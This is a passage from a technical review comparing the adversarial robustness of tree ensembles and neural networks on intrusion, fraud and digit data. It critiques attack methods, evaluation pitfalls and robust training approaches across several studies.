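| UNSW-NB15 | Forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
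| HIKARI-2021 | Forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

Testing with ZOO alone would suggest that XGBoost is more robust than the random forest on all four datasets, but the forest scored higher on three of them under Square Attack. On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost, whereas Square Attack reduced its score to 0.362 with less than a sixth as many queries. Over five repetitions with different random seeds, the gap between XGBoost's scores under the two attacks averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset, with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

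ZOO fails here because the two nearby inputs it compares usually lie in the same box, so it estimates a slope of zero. Rajhans and Khawarey tested whether more queries would help. On the phishing data, XGBoost's score stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO sampled 12% or 100% of the features. In another test, it stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. They conclude that the failure is intrinsic to the flat pieces of XGBoost's output. However, neither test varied the spacing between the two inputs. In the small tree example earlier, a wider spacing revealed the nearest threshold, so it might also make ZOO work better on XGBoost.

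ZOO did more damage to the forests than to the XGBoost models. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute this to averaging, which they say makes a forest's boundary smoother, but averaging doesn't remove the flat pieces. The number of thresholds may matter more. A tree in these forests, at depth 12, can have 4,095 splits, while a tree in the XGBoost models, at depth 6, can have only 63, so two nearby inputs are more likely to lie on opposite sides of a threshold in the forests.

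Square Attack may also have missed adversarial examples, because it had only 150 queries. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000. A longer search could lower every score in the last column, possibly by different amounts. On NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021, the forest leads by only 0.022 and 0.054. With 300 test records, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so these leads could be due to chance. The differences on the other two datasets are much larger, with the forest doing better on the phishing data and XGBoost on UNSW-NB15. The leaf-tuple attack or the mixed-integer program could show how much of either difference comes from Square Attack's search.

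### Why the network's scores are not comparable

Rajhans and Khawarey also tested a neural network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units, on the first two datasets. They attacked it only with white-box methods, namely PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
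| Phishing | 0.857 | 0.610 | 0.725 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.774 | 0.692 | 0.733 |

On UNSW-NB15, the network's lowest score is 0.692, compared with 0.299 for XGBoost and 0.184 for the forest. This gap is weak evidence of a large advantage for the network, because FGSM tries one altered record per budget, while Square Attack tries up to 150. Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on FGSM alone, since its inventors never meant it as a strong test of robustness.

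Rajhans and Khawarey left out black-box attacks on the network because they consider white-box attacks strictly stronger. This is true of the best possible white-box attack, since an attacker who knows the model's internals can also run any black-box attack on it. But FGSM, or PGD with a particular step size, may not be stronger than every black-box attack.

The network also started from a much lower accuracy, which lowers its score relative to the trees because the score averages accuracy over all budgets, including zero. A weak attack raises the network's score, and the published numbers don't show which effect is larger. A fairer test would run Square Attack on the network with the same 300 records and 150 queries, and add a properly tuned gradient attack.

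### An iterated attack that could not spend its budget

PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, because it can follow the gradient as it changes. In this study it did less on both datasets because its steps were too small. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature at most 0.10 from its original value, and six of the ten budgets were larger than that. FGSM always moved features by the full budget ε.

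A test on UNSW-NB15 with other step sizes fits this explanation. A lower score means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Largest possible change to a feature before the limit ε applies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

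PGD becomes stronger than FGSM only when ten steps are enough to cover the largest budget, 0.30.

The numbers in an earlier conference paper by the same two researchers, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026), fit as well. It used the same ten steps of 0.01 on phishing data. The network's accuracy was about 0.91 without an attack. At ε = 0.30 it was 0.30 under FGSM but about 0.72 under PGD. If PGD's budget effectively stopped growing at 0.10, accuracy should fall until then and stay at 0.72 afterwards. With a steady fall, the average over all budgets would be

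⅓ · (0.91 + 0.72)/2 + ⅔ · 0.72 ≈ 0.75

The paper reports 0.76. A steady fall over the whole range would have given about 0.82.

Rajhans and Khawarey explain the result differently, and their arithmetic is wrong. They write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full budget at ε = 0.30, but the steps add up to 0.10, a third of it. They also attribute the result to small budgets, where PGD overshoots the limit and has to move features back. That correction puts a feature exactly at the limit, where FGSM also puts it. At ε = 0.033, PGD can reach the limit in four steps and use the remaining six to improve the attack.

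The recommended step size of ε/10 for ten steps is much better than a fixed 0.01, but a feature can change by the full ε only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. With a step of ε/5, it could still change by ε if a few steps went the other way.

### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues list several checks that can catch failures like these. An iterated attack should beat a one-step attack, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful. Gradient attacks on a network should do better than gradient-free ones. If they don't, the network may be masking its gradients, or the attack may be poorly configured. This comparison isn't informative for trees, because gradient attacks fail on them regardless.

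Doubling the number of steps is another useful check, since an attack that has converged should not improve. This would have exposed the problem with PGD, because twenty steps of 0.01 can reach 0.20. But it would have missed ZOO's failure on the phishing data, where ten times as many steps made no difference even though ZOO's result was still far from the model's robust accuracy.

Accuracy under attack should also never exceed clean accuracy, since an attacker can always leave the input alone. In the conference paper, a robustly trained network for UNSW-NB15 had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but averaged 0.78 under FGSM and 0.92 under PGD. Either the attacks changed some wrong predictions into right ones or the calculation contains an error. Counting the unchanged input as one of the attacker's options rules out such results.

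Researchers don't always accept these checks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a reply from the developers of Sabre, a published defence, to criticism of their evaluation. They argued that iterated attacks need not beat one-step attacks, because common implementations also alter inputs that the model already gets wrong. That may explain an odd average, but stopping the attack as soon as the label is wrong would remove the problem. They also declined to test random noise because, they said, their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. This confuses the threat model with the search method. A threat model can limit what the attacker knows and changes, but the attacker can find a permitted change by any method, including random sampling.

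### Making the attacks comparable

Each family should face the strongest attack known for it. For trees this means an exact method if it finishes in time, and otherwise an attack that reads the thresholds, such as the leaf-tuple attack. For networks it means PGD with tuned steps and several restarts, or AutoAttack, together with a gradient-free attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, shows how much this choice can matter for a single network. The study tests four intrusion detectors, including a small convolutional network. At a budget of 0.5 standard deviations on log-transformed features, the share of altered attack traffic that this network still detected depended on the attack:

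| Attack on the convolutional network | Traffic still detected |
|---|---|
| Random changes of size ε | 96.7% |
| FGSM, computed on a different network | 78.9% |
| PGD, computed on a different network | 75.8% |
| PGD, computed on the network itself | 22.0% |
| SimBA | 18.7% |

SimBA is a black-box attack that raises or lowers one feature at a time by ε and keeps the change if this lowers the model's suspicion score. An evaluation that used only attacks computed on another network would have missed most of the successful changes.

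Combining attacks input by input, so that an input counts as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it, is better than reporting only the attack with the best average. If one attack fools a model on 200 of 1,000 inputs and another fools it on 150 different ones, accuracy is 80% under the first and 85% under the second, but only 65% against an attacker who tries both. Carlini and colleagues recommend using this worst result per input because it also prevents inconclusive comparisons in which model A does better against one attack and model B against another.

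Running one black-box attack on every model family is a useful extra check. Zaro used SimBA on all four detectors. At ε = 0.2, the two networks detected 90.9% and 94.6% of the traffic under SimBA, compared with 97.0% and 98.7% under white-box PGD. The lower detection under SimBA could mean that PGD was too weak, or it could come from the samples, which differed between the two attacks. The PGD sample had 14,642 records, 1.7% of them from the two rarest types of attack traffic. The SimBA sample had 2,253 records, 11.2% of them from those two types. Zaro found the networks least robust on these types, so the mix could explain the whole difference. Running both attacks on the same records would settle whether it does.

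Comparing models under the same attack also requires a common limit on the total change to each input. In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) ran one label-only attack on eight models, including a random forest, XGBoost and transformers. It succeeded on 95% to 100% of the inputs for every model and dataset. They fixed the step size and the number of iterations, but did not report success at a common limit on the total change. Because the attack succeeded on nearly every input, its success rate can't be used to rank the models. The attack also weights each feature by its importance to the model under attack, so the same change can have a different size for a forest than for a transformer.

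Testing a range of budgets helps with both problems. A wide enough range includes budgets where the models differ and shows whether the attack succeeds on every input once the budget is large enough. Carlini and colleagues treat an attack that still fails with an unlimited budget as a sign of an error. ZOO's nearly flat curve for XGBoost would have been a reason to check for such an error. If some features are immutable, however, even a perfect attack may never reach a 100% success rate. In that case, one can run the attack once without that restriction, just to test whether it works.

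A comparison should label each number with the bound it represents. For the trees, Zaro solved the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues for up to 200 records of each type of attack traffic. At ε = 0.2, the forest's robust detection rate was between 99.8% and 99.9%, and XGBoost's was 100.0% after rounding. SimBA had found almost no adversarial examples for the trees, in this case because almost none existed. This holds only for an attacker limited to changing 42 of the 82 features. Zaro suspects that the trees rely mainly on the other 40, but did not test this.

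The networks' figures are only upper bounds, because Zaro did not run a verifier on them. The trees are still more robust at this budget, since their lower bounds exceed the networks' upper bounds and a better attack on the networks could only widen the gap. The samples differ somewhat, but those for the exact method contain a larger share of the rare types that were hardest for the networks. We can't draw this kind of conclusion from the scores of Rajhans and Khawarey, because they are all upper bounds.

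## Model size, tuning and robust training

Exact methods and strong attacks measure the robustness of one trained model, but each model family contains many. A forest can have ten shallow trees or a thousand deep ones, and a network can have one small layer or many large ones. Anyone comparing families has to decide which model of each to test and whether to train it to resist attacks.

### What equal size could mean

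One option is to give every model about the same number of parameters. The boosted model and the network that Kantchelian and colleagues trained in 2016 happen to come close to this. Each of the boosted model's 1,000 trees has up to 15 splits, each defined by a feature and a threshold, and up to 16 leaf values, so the model stores up to 46,000 numbers. The network has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units, for a total of about 52,600 weights and biases.

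Changing one leaf value changes the score only for inputs that reach that leaf, while changing a weight in the network's first layer can affect almost every input. A forest's parameter count is also hard to choose in advance. A depth of 22 would allow about four million splits per tree, but a tree can't have more leaves than training examples, and there were only 11,876.

There are three other ways to match the models, and each answers a different question:

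| Models matched by | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Which family is more robust for a given amount of memory? | A parameter does different work in each family |
| Clean accuracy | Among models that do equally well without an attacker, which is hardest to fool? | One may have to make the more accurate family worse |
| Tuning effort | What would a team with a fixed amount of computing time end up with? | The result depends on how fast each method runs |
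| Best model of each family | How robust can each family be? | The search may have missed the best model |

Kantchelian and colleagues tuned each kind of model for the lowest test error. The boosted trees and the network both had an error of 0.25% and the forest 0.20%, a difference of one image in 1,990. Clean accuracy therefore can't explain a difference in robustness between these models. On a harder task, where one family is clearly more accurate, matching clean accuracy would mean testing a less accurate version of that family than anyone would use.

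In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) matched tuning effort instead, giving each of eight ways of training tree ensembles up to 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and checking robustness. Two of the eight could not finish on the three larger datasets. Equal time may not have meant equally good tuning, because the ordinary boosted trees had lower clean accuracy than the ordinary forest on all six datasets, for example 85% against 92% on a set of radar signals.

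Robustness also depends on the objective used for tuning. Gerlach and colleagues tuned for clean and robust accuracy together. On German credit data, ordinary forests tuned this way had a robust accuracy of 70%, and four methods of robust training reached 69% to 72%. But tuning for robustness can also favour models that mostly predict the most common class, because no change to the input can alter the output of a model that always predicts the same label. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that this happened with some of their boosted models for fraud detection.

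For someone choosing a model, the most useful comparison is probably one where each model is tuned with equal effort towards the same goal. Clean accuracy should appear next to robust accuracy so that readers can see whether the tuning worked.

### How settings shape a tree ensemble

Each extra level of depth roughly doubles the number of thresholds a tree can have. Deep trees can enclose single training examples, including mislabelled ones, in small boxes, which can put a decision boundary close to nearby inputs.

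Gerlach and colleagues measured this effect on forests with depths from 3 to 9 and between 5 and 125 trees. For each forest, they used the mixed-integer program to find the L∞ budget at which an attacker can fool the forest on about a tenth of the inputs it classifies correctly. This budget tended to shrink as the trees got deeper on census, credit and fraud data, but showed no clear trend on the radar data. Once a forest had enough trees, adding more had little or no effect. These results describe the most fragile tenth of the inputs, and the typical input could behave differently.

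Shallow trees are not necessarily robust, however, because depth limits how many thresholds a tree has but not where they lie. A stump has only one split, but if that split is at a pixel brightness of 0.01, raising a black pixel by 0.01 crosses the threshold.

In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether reducing tree depth could replace robust training. They varied the depth and number of trees in boosted models that classify handwritten digits. The normally trained models were much easier to fool than the robustly trained ones, no matter how shallow the trees were. Reducing the depth also greatly lowered clean accuracy in small ensembles.

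Exact results from the same year agree. With a budget of 0.3 on the digits 2 and 6, Andriushchenko and Hein found a robust accuracy of 0.1% for normally trained stumps and 10.4% for trees of depth 4. The stumps were less robust than the deeper trees on six of the eight datasets tested. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for single trees of depth 4 or less on three datasets about credit and criminal justice. An L1 attack cut the accuracy of every tree but one by at least 60%. The features were binary, so the attacker had to flip their values rather than adjust them slightly, but a shallow tree checks so few features that flipping one or two can be enough to change its prediction.

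Adding trees to a boosted model can make it more or less robust. Chen and colleagues measured the average L∞ change that a label-only attack needed to cause a misclassification as they added trees to normally trained models. On handwritten digits, it rose from 0.033 with 20 trees to 0.072 with 200. On forest cover types, it fell from 0.066 to 0.055, while clean accuracy rose from 82.8% to 93.0%. Label-only attacks can find changes much larger than the smallest one that would work, so part of these trends may come from the attack.

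The learning rate sets how far one tree can move the score. Suppose crossing a threshold changes a tree's leaf value from +1 to −1. With a learning rate of 0.5 the score falls by 1, and with 0.1 it falls by 0.2. If an input has a score of 0.9, its predicted class flips after one such crossing at the higher rate and after five at the lower rate. The lower rate makes the model more robust only if the five thresholds lie in different places. But at a low rate each tree corrects only a little of the error, so the next tree may well choose the same threshold, and an attacker could then cross all five at once.

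Subsampling helps spread out the thresholds. If each tree sees a different sample of the training data, five trees might split the same feature at 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49. For an input at 0.50, a single tree's threshold could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.09 away. A majority vote flips only when three trees change, which takes a little over 0.05, so the forest avoids the worst case of a threshold only 0.01 away. Sampling the features as well makes the trees rely on different features, which helps mainly against an attacker who can change only a few.

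### A tuning study that measured time

Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, in *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security* (2025), recommend choosing the number of trees as a defence. They trained a forest and two kinds of boosted model to detect intrusions in a car's internal network and attacked them only with ZOO. For each number of trees, they estimated from about five minutes of computation how long ZOO would need to generate 92,270 altered records.

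| Model | Estimated time with about 90 trees | Extra time per added tree |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 33 hours | 1,244 s |
| Gradient boosting (scikit-learn) | 2 hours | 25 s |
| XGBoost | 9 hours | 33 s |

They conclude that adding trees makes the random forest and the scikit-learn boosted model harder to attack, and they recommend the forest as the most robust.

The experiment measures only how long one attack program takes on one computer. The total time is the number of queries multiplied by the time per query. ZOO's settings largely determine the number of queries, while every added tree makes each prediction slower. The attack can therefore take longer even if the nearest adversarial example is no farther from the original input. A faster computer, or an attack that uses the trees' split thresholds directly, would remove most of the delay. More trees would also slow the detector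 during normal use.

Barletta and colleagues did not report the size or success rate of the adversarial changes as the number of trees grew, so their results can't be used to rank the models by robustness. Even success rates would be hard to interpret, because ZOO has a poor record against trees. Computing exact distances for forests with 10, 50 and 100 trees would test Barletta and colleagues' claim directly. Gerlach and colleagues' exact results on other datasets suggest that the number of trees would make little difference.

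### How settings shape a network

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on at a flat surface in the input space, and the decision boundary can bend only where it meets one of these surfaces. A wider layer allows more bends. With more layers, later units act on a function that already bends, so adding layers can increase the number of linear pieces much faster than widening a single layer.

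Depth can also make slopes steeper. If each layer can stretch a change by up to a factor of 2, the Lipschitz constant is at most 2 for one layer and at most 8 for three. An input with a score of 1 is then guaranteed to be at least 0.5 from the decision boundary with one layer, but only at least 0.125 with three. The real distances may be much larger, because the layers rarely all stretch the same change as far as they can.

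Regularisation usually penalises large weights, which tends to make slopes gentler but doesn't always move the boundary. For example, halving all the weights and the constant in the last layer halves both the slope and the score, but leaves each input's label and distance from the boundary unchanged.

The kind of penalty also affects robustness. Kantchelian and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, one with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (L1) and one with a penalty on the sum of their squares (L2). Both had a test error of 1.5%, but the L1 model was clearly easier to fool. They explain that the L1 penalty concentrates large weights on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels move the score a lot.

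### Why robust training needs larger models

A robust model has to give the right label everywhere in the box of allowed perturbations around each example. Even when a straight line can separate two groups of examples, a boundary that separates their boxes may have to bend many times. In 2018, Madry and colleagues argued that adversarial training therefore needs larger networks to reach good accuracy.

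Tree models can also need more capacity for robust training. Chen and colleagues used deeper trees for their robust boosted models on three of eleven datasets to keep accuracy close to that of normal training. A comparison that fixes the depth at the best value for normal training can put the robust version at a disadvantage.

Recent work on networks supports the link between size and robustness, but only indirectly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits this formula to image models with very different architectures and training methods:

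attack success rate in % = 141.18 − 13.39 · log10(number of parameters)

According to this formula, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the success rate from about 34% to 21%. But this rate is an average over random changes, masks, and corrupted or restyled images, none of which are found by searching for the worst change within a budget.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input. In a synthetic task, a model under an attack of size ρ needs extra examples to keep its error at a fixed level, and the number of extra examples grows roughly with ρ². That number fell at each step as the capacity setting rose from 16 to 256.

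Neither result comes from an experiment that trains one architecture robustly at several sizes and then attacks each version at the same worst-case budget. That experiment would be easy to run on a tabular task, where networks are small. Until someone runs it on the task at hand, retuning the size for robust training is safer than reusing the best size from normal training.

### Robust training for trees

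Normal training minimises the loss on the training examples as they are. Robust training minimises the loss under the worst permitted change to each one:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δi‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xi + δi; θ), yi)

Here θ stands for everything that training can adjust, such as thresholds and leaf values or weights.

Chen and colleagues apply this idea to each split. For a split on feature j at threshold t, an attacker can move only the examples within ε of t to the other side. Their criterion takes the lowest score S that the attacker can cause, and picks the split for which this lowest score is highest:

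(j*, t*) = argmax over (j, t) of min over permitted changes of S(j, t)

In their example with ten points, one split classifies eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can cause every point to be misclassified. Another split classifies only seven correctly, but an attacker can't move any of those seven across it. Normal training picks the first split, and robust training picks the second.

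Finding a split's exact minimum score would mean deciding which side each nearby example goes to, which is too slow to repeat for every possible split. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore take the lowest score from only four cases: no example moves, all nearby examples go left, all go right, or all swap sides.

This criterion is computed one node at a time and doesn't account for what the attacker can do to the other trees. Andriushchenko and Hein instead add up the worst values each training example can reach in every tree so far. This sum is the per-tree bound described earlier. Each new split has to reduce the loss computed from it.

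For example, suppose a positive training example has a worst-case total of 0.5, so its loss is e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61. A new tree outputs +0.3 on the example's side of its threshold and −0.3 on the other. If the threshold is more than ε away, the loss falls to e^−0.8 ≈ 0.45. If it is closer, the method uses −0.3 and the loss rises to e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82. The method therefore tends to choose thresholds that few examples can cross. It also prunes each tree so that adding it always lowers the bound on the training loss.

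Robust training puts almost all of the model's thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, while normal training puts many of them close to 0 or 1. More than 80% of the pixels in the digit images are either 0 or 1. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 and lower a white one to 0.7, but can't move either across a threshold between those values.

### Adversarial boosting and the hardened model

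Kantchelian and colleagues had tried a simpler approach, adversarial boosting, in 2016. At every round, they changed up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images to make the current model as wrong as possible. They added the changed images, correctly labeled, to the originals and then trained the next tree. Across 1,000 rounds, more than 11 million changed images were used in training. They had to raise the tree depth from 4 to 6 to get an acceptable error rate, which ended at 0.20%.

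The hardened model was the most robust of all the models tested under L0, but under L1, L2 and L∞ it was easier to fool than the original boosted trees. The hardened model's distances are only upper bounds, but under those three norms they were already below the original's exact distances, so the drop is certain. The L0 gain is less certain, because a longer search might have found smaller changes.

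Chen and colleagues suggest that the weakness arises because boosting never revises earlier trees. The fragile trees from the first rounds stay in the model, and only later trees learn from later adversarial examples. The L0 norm probably matters more, because changing a pixel by 0.01 counts the same under L0 as changing it by 1, so this training doesn't discourage thresholds very close to an input.

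When Andriushchenko and Hein repeated adversarial boosting with L∞ changes, it did improve L∞ robustness on most datasets. The table compares it with the other methods for boosted trees of depth 4. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then exact robust accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | ε | Normal training | Adversarial boosting | Worst-case splits | Minimised bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 99.3 / 19.0 | 100.0 / 73.0 | 99.3 / 86.9 | 99.3 / 93.4 |
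| Diabetes | 0.05 | 77.3 / 44.8 | 73.4 / 53.2 | 77.9 / 59.7 | 72.7 / 64.3 |
| RNA sequences | 0.025 | 96.6 / 62.4 | 89.1 / 75.2 | 89.8 / 75.8 | 93.1 / 78.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 99.6 / 10.4 | 97.7 / 84.9 | 99.5 / 93.1 | 99.3 / 96.2 |
| Speed limit and roadworks signs | 8/255 | 99.1 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 91.6 | 98.5 / 90.3 | 97.4 / 95.3 |

Minimising the bound gave the highest robust accuracy on all eight datasets in the study. Its clean accuracy ranged from 4.6 points below that of normal training to 0.4 points above. On the road signs in the last row, the other two methods produced less robust trees than normal training, so robust training doesn't guarantee a more robust model.

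### Robust training for networks

The usual robust training method for neural networks is adversarial training. Before each update, PGD searches for a change to each training example that increases the loss, and the update then reduces the loss on the changed examples. Unlike a boosting round, each update adjusts the whole model. With ten PGD steps, an update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

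Categorical fields make the search harder. Kireev and colleagues' attack searches through real category values within a money budget, but it took 1 to 10 seconds per record, so one pass through 100,000 records would take between 28 hours and 12 days. For training, they instead let PGD use mixtures of categories, such as 90% one email provider and 10% another, while keeping the total cost within the budget.

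They also found a way to pass this robustness on to trees. The first layer of their network turns each category into a short list of numbers, called an embedding. They trained the embeddings so that affordable changes do little harm, and then merged those that were very close together. Without merging, a tree could still split between two almost identical values. Ordinary tree training on the merged embeddings gave these clean and robust accuracies, in percent:

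| Task and attacker's budget | Forest | Forest with robust embeddings | LightGBM | LightGBM with robust embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payment fraud, $10 | 83.6 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 81.2 / 53.9 | 79.3 / 78.5 |
| Bank account fraud, $1 | 72.3 / 42.8 | 65.8 / 65.8 | 74.1 / 49.2 | 68.1 / 67.5 |
| Card fraud, $100 | 78.0 / 55.2 | 73.4 / 66.7 | 83.1 / 69.9 | 79.6 / 72.5 |

The embeddings lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 to 6.5 points. The robust accuracies were measured with an attack, so they are upper bounds. Two of the forests lost no accuracy under attack, probably because, after merging, most changes within the attacker's budget no longer altered the forests' inputs. If a study compares such a forest with a network that has no robust embeddings, the difference may come from the embeddings alone.

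### The cost of robust trees in 2025

Robust training takes longer than normal training, but the difference is now small for some tree methods. The table shows median clean and robust accuracy, in percent, from Gerlach and colleagues. Groot is a faster way to compute worst-case splits.

| Method | Payment fraud | Malware | German credit | Training time, payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77 / 10 | 58 / 41 | 73 / 70 | 0.3 s |
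| Ordinary boosted trees | 76 / 3 | 56 / 45 | 69 / 66 | 2.2 s |
| Forest, Groot | 77 / 76 | 59 / 58 | 70 / 69 | 2.5 s |
| Forest, splits of Chen and colleagues | 76 / 73 | 60 / 57 | 74 / 71 | 2.2 s |
| Boosted trees, splits of Chen and colleagues | 74 / 41 | 59 / 46 | 73 / 70 | 3.1 s |
| Boosted stumps, minimised bound | 78 / 78 | 60 / 60 | 73 / 72 | 47 min |

On the fraud data, Groot made the forest far more robust without reducing its clean accuracy, and added about two seconds to training. Minimising the bound made the forest slightly more robust than Groot did, but took over a thousand times as long. Neither method improved robustness much on the credit data, where the ordinary forest's robust accuracy was already close to its clean accuracy.

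The fraud result depends on a tiny perturbation budget of 0.00015. Gerlach and colleagues had chosen this budget because it fooled ordinary forests on about a tenth of the inputs, yet here it cut the ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. The forests came from separate tuning runs, so either the tuning settings have a very large effect on robustness on this dataset, or many inputs lie at almost exactly this distance from a threshold. Results at several budgets would help to show which explanation is right.

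Tuning for robustness involves checking every candidate model as well as training it. The two kinds of robust forest took 10 to 100 times as long to check as to train, while the stumps trained with the bound took about a tenth as long to check as to train. A method that is quick to train may get fewer tuning attempts in a fixed number of hours than its training time suggests.

### Comparing like with like

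Robust training can change a model's robustness more than the choice of family does. Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees and forests on the digits 2 and 6, both normally and for ε = 0.3. These are the exact average L∞ distances:

| | Normal training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.064 | 0.315 |
| Random forest | 0.121 | 0.341 |

The forest is more robust than the boosted trees in both columns, but comparing robustly trained boosted trees with a normally trained forest would make the boosted trees look 2.6 times as robust. Comparisons should therefore match undefended models with each other and defended models with each other. Comparing undefended models is useful to someone who will train with standard software, while comparing defended models is useful to someone willing to accept the drawbacks of robust training.

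The defended models also need training against the same threat. Kantchelian's hardened model shows what can go wrong if the norm differs, and the budget matters too. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their trees on Square Attack examples with a larger ε than they used for their network, so the two families' gains are not comparable. The training ε doesn't have to equal the test ε. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the training ε together with the other settings, which is fair if every family is tuned this way and faces the same test budget.

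Each model family should also get a good robust training method. On the digits 2 and 6, boosted trees reached a robust accuracy of 84.9% with adversarial boosting and 96.2% with the minimised bound. A defended network with a robust accuracy of 90% would rank between the two.

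## What experiments on the same task have found

Researchers who attacked tree ensembles and neural networks on the same task have reached opposite rankings. Trees were the least robust models on handwritten digits in 2016, but far more robust than the networks on intrusion data in 2026. On loan, phishing and hospital records in 2025, both tree models ranked between the best and the worst networks. In most of these experiments, one family had some advantage, often that it faced a weaker attack.

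### Telling 2s from 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues attacked seven normally trained models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6. They used 100 test images that every model classified correctly, so ordinary mistakes did not affect the comparison. For each image and model, they looked for the smallest change that flips the label, measuring size by the L0, L1, L2 and L∞ norms.

| Model | Test error | How they computed the distances |
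|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | Exactly |
| Random forest | 0.20% | Exactly |
| Two linear models | 1.5% each | Exactly |
| Maxout network | 0.20% | Exactly |
| Network with three hidden layers of tanh units | 0.25% | By attack |
| Kernel machine | 0.25% | By attack |

The two tree ensembles had the smallest distances under all four norms. Even the linear models, which had six times the test error of the boosted trees, were harder to fool than either ensemble.

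This part of the experiment doesn't prove that the network was more robust, because it used exact distances for the trees but an attack on the tanh network. As explained earlier, that difference favours the network, which is also the model that ranked as more robust. The same ranking would have been conclusive if the experiment had used exact distances for the network and an attack on the trees. The attack may also have been weak, since a tanh unit is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs, which can leave a gradient attack with very small gradients to follow.

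The maxout network gives much better evidence, because its distances are exact as well. It scores each digit with the largest of thirty linear functions and subtracts one score from the other:

f(x) = max over i of (ai·x + ci) − max over j of (bj·x + dj)

The maxout network's 60 linear functions have 785 numbers each, about 47,000 in total, which is close to the size of the boosted model. Its test error equals the forest's. On these images, this one small network was still more robust than both tree ensembles under every norm. The tanh network's distances were very similar to the maxout network's, which makes a large error in them less likely but doesn't rule it out.

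The position of the thresholds probably explains part of the result. Normal training puts many of them close to 0 or 1 on these digits. A split at 0.01 separates black pixels from white ones as well as a split at 0.5 does, so normal training does little to favor the safer threshold.

That can't explain the L0 result, because L0 doesn't measure how far each pixel moves. The trees must also have been sensitive to large changes in a few pixels. Leaf values limit how much any one feature can change a tree ensemble's output, but that limit did not protect these two models. The networks had a similar limit, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

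The experiment covers one pair of digits and one trained model of each kind. It was good evidence in 2016 that tree ensembles are not inherently robust, which few people had tested. It is much weaker evidence for records with fields like income or connection time, where the values don't cluster at two extremes.

### Forests and boosted trees

Gradient-boosted trees and random forests can be compared using exact distances for both, with a larger distance meaning a more robust model. Zhang and colleagues computed these distances to test their leaf-tuple attack rather than to rank the models, but their tables can be used to compare them.

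| Dataset | Boosted trees, L2 | Forest, L2 | Boosted trees, L∞ | Forest, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.280 | 0.402 | 0.222 | 0.332 |
| Diabetes | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.056 | 0.103 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.121 |
| Clothing | 0.049 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| ijcnn (22 features) | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| All ten digits | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The forest was more robust on four of these six datasets and the boosted trees on two, and the order was the same under both norms. On three larger datasets, the forest also had a greater L∞ distance than the boosted trees: 0.002 against 0.0008 on web spam, 0.048 against 0.028 on forest cover types, and 0.006 against 0.004 on HIGGS.

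The size of the lead depends on the norm. On the digits 2 and 6, the forest's distance is 86% larger in L∞ but only 6% larger in L2. One can work out why from the two distances. If an altered image changes k pixels by at most t each, its L2 length is at most t·√k, and this can't be smaller than the minimal L2 distance. Taking t as the minimal L∞ distance gives

k ≥ (L2 distance / L∞ distance)²

Based on the average distances, the nearest L∞ adversarial example must change at least about eight pixels for the boosted trees and at least about three for the forest. Changing more pixels by the same amount increases the L2 distance but not the L∞ distance, so much of the forest's lead disappears under L2.

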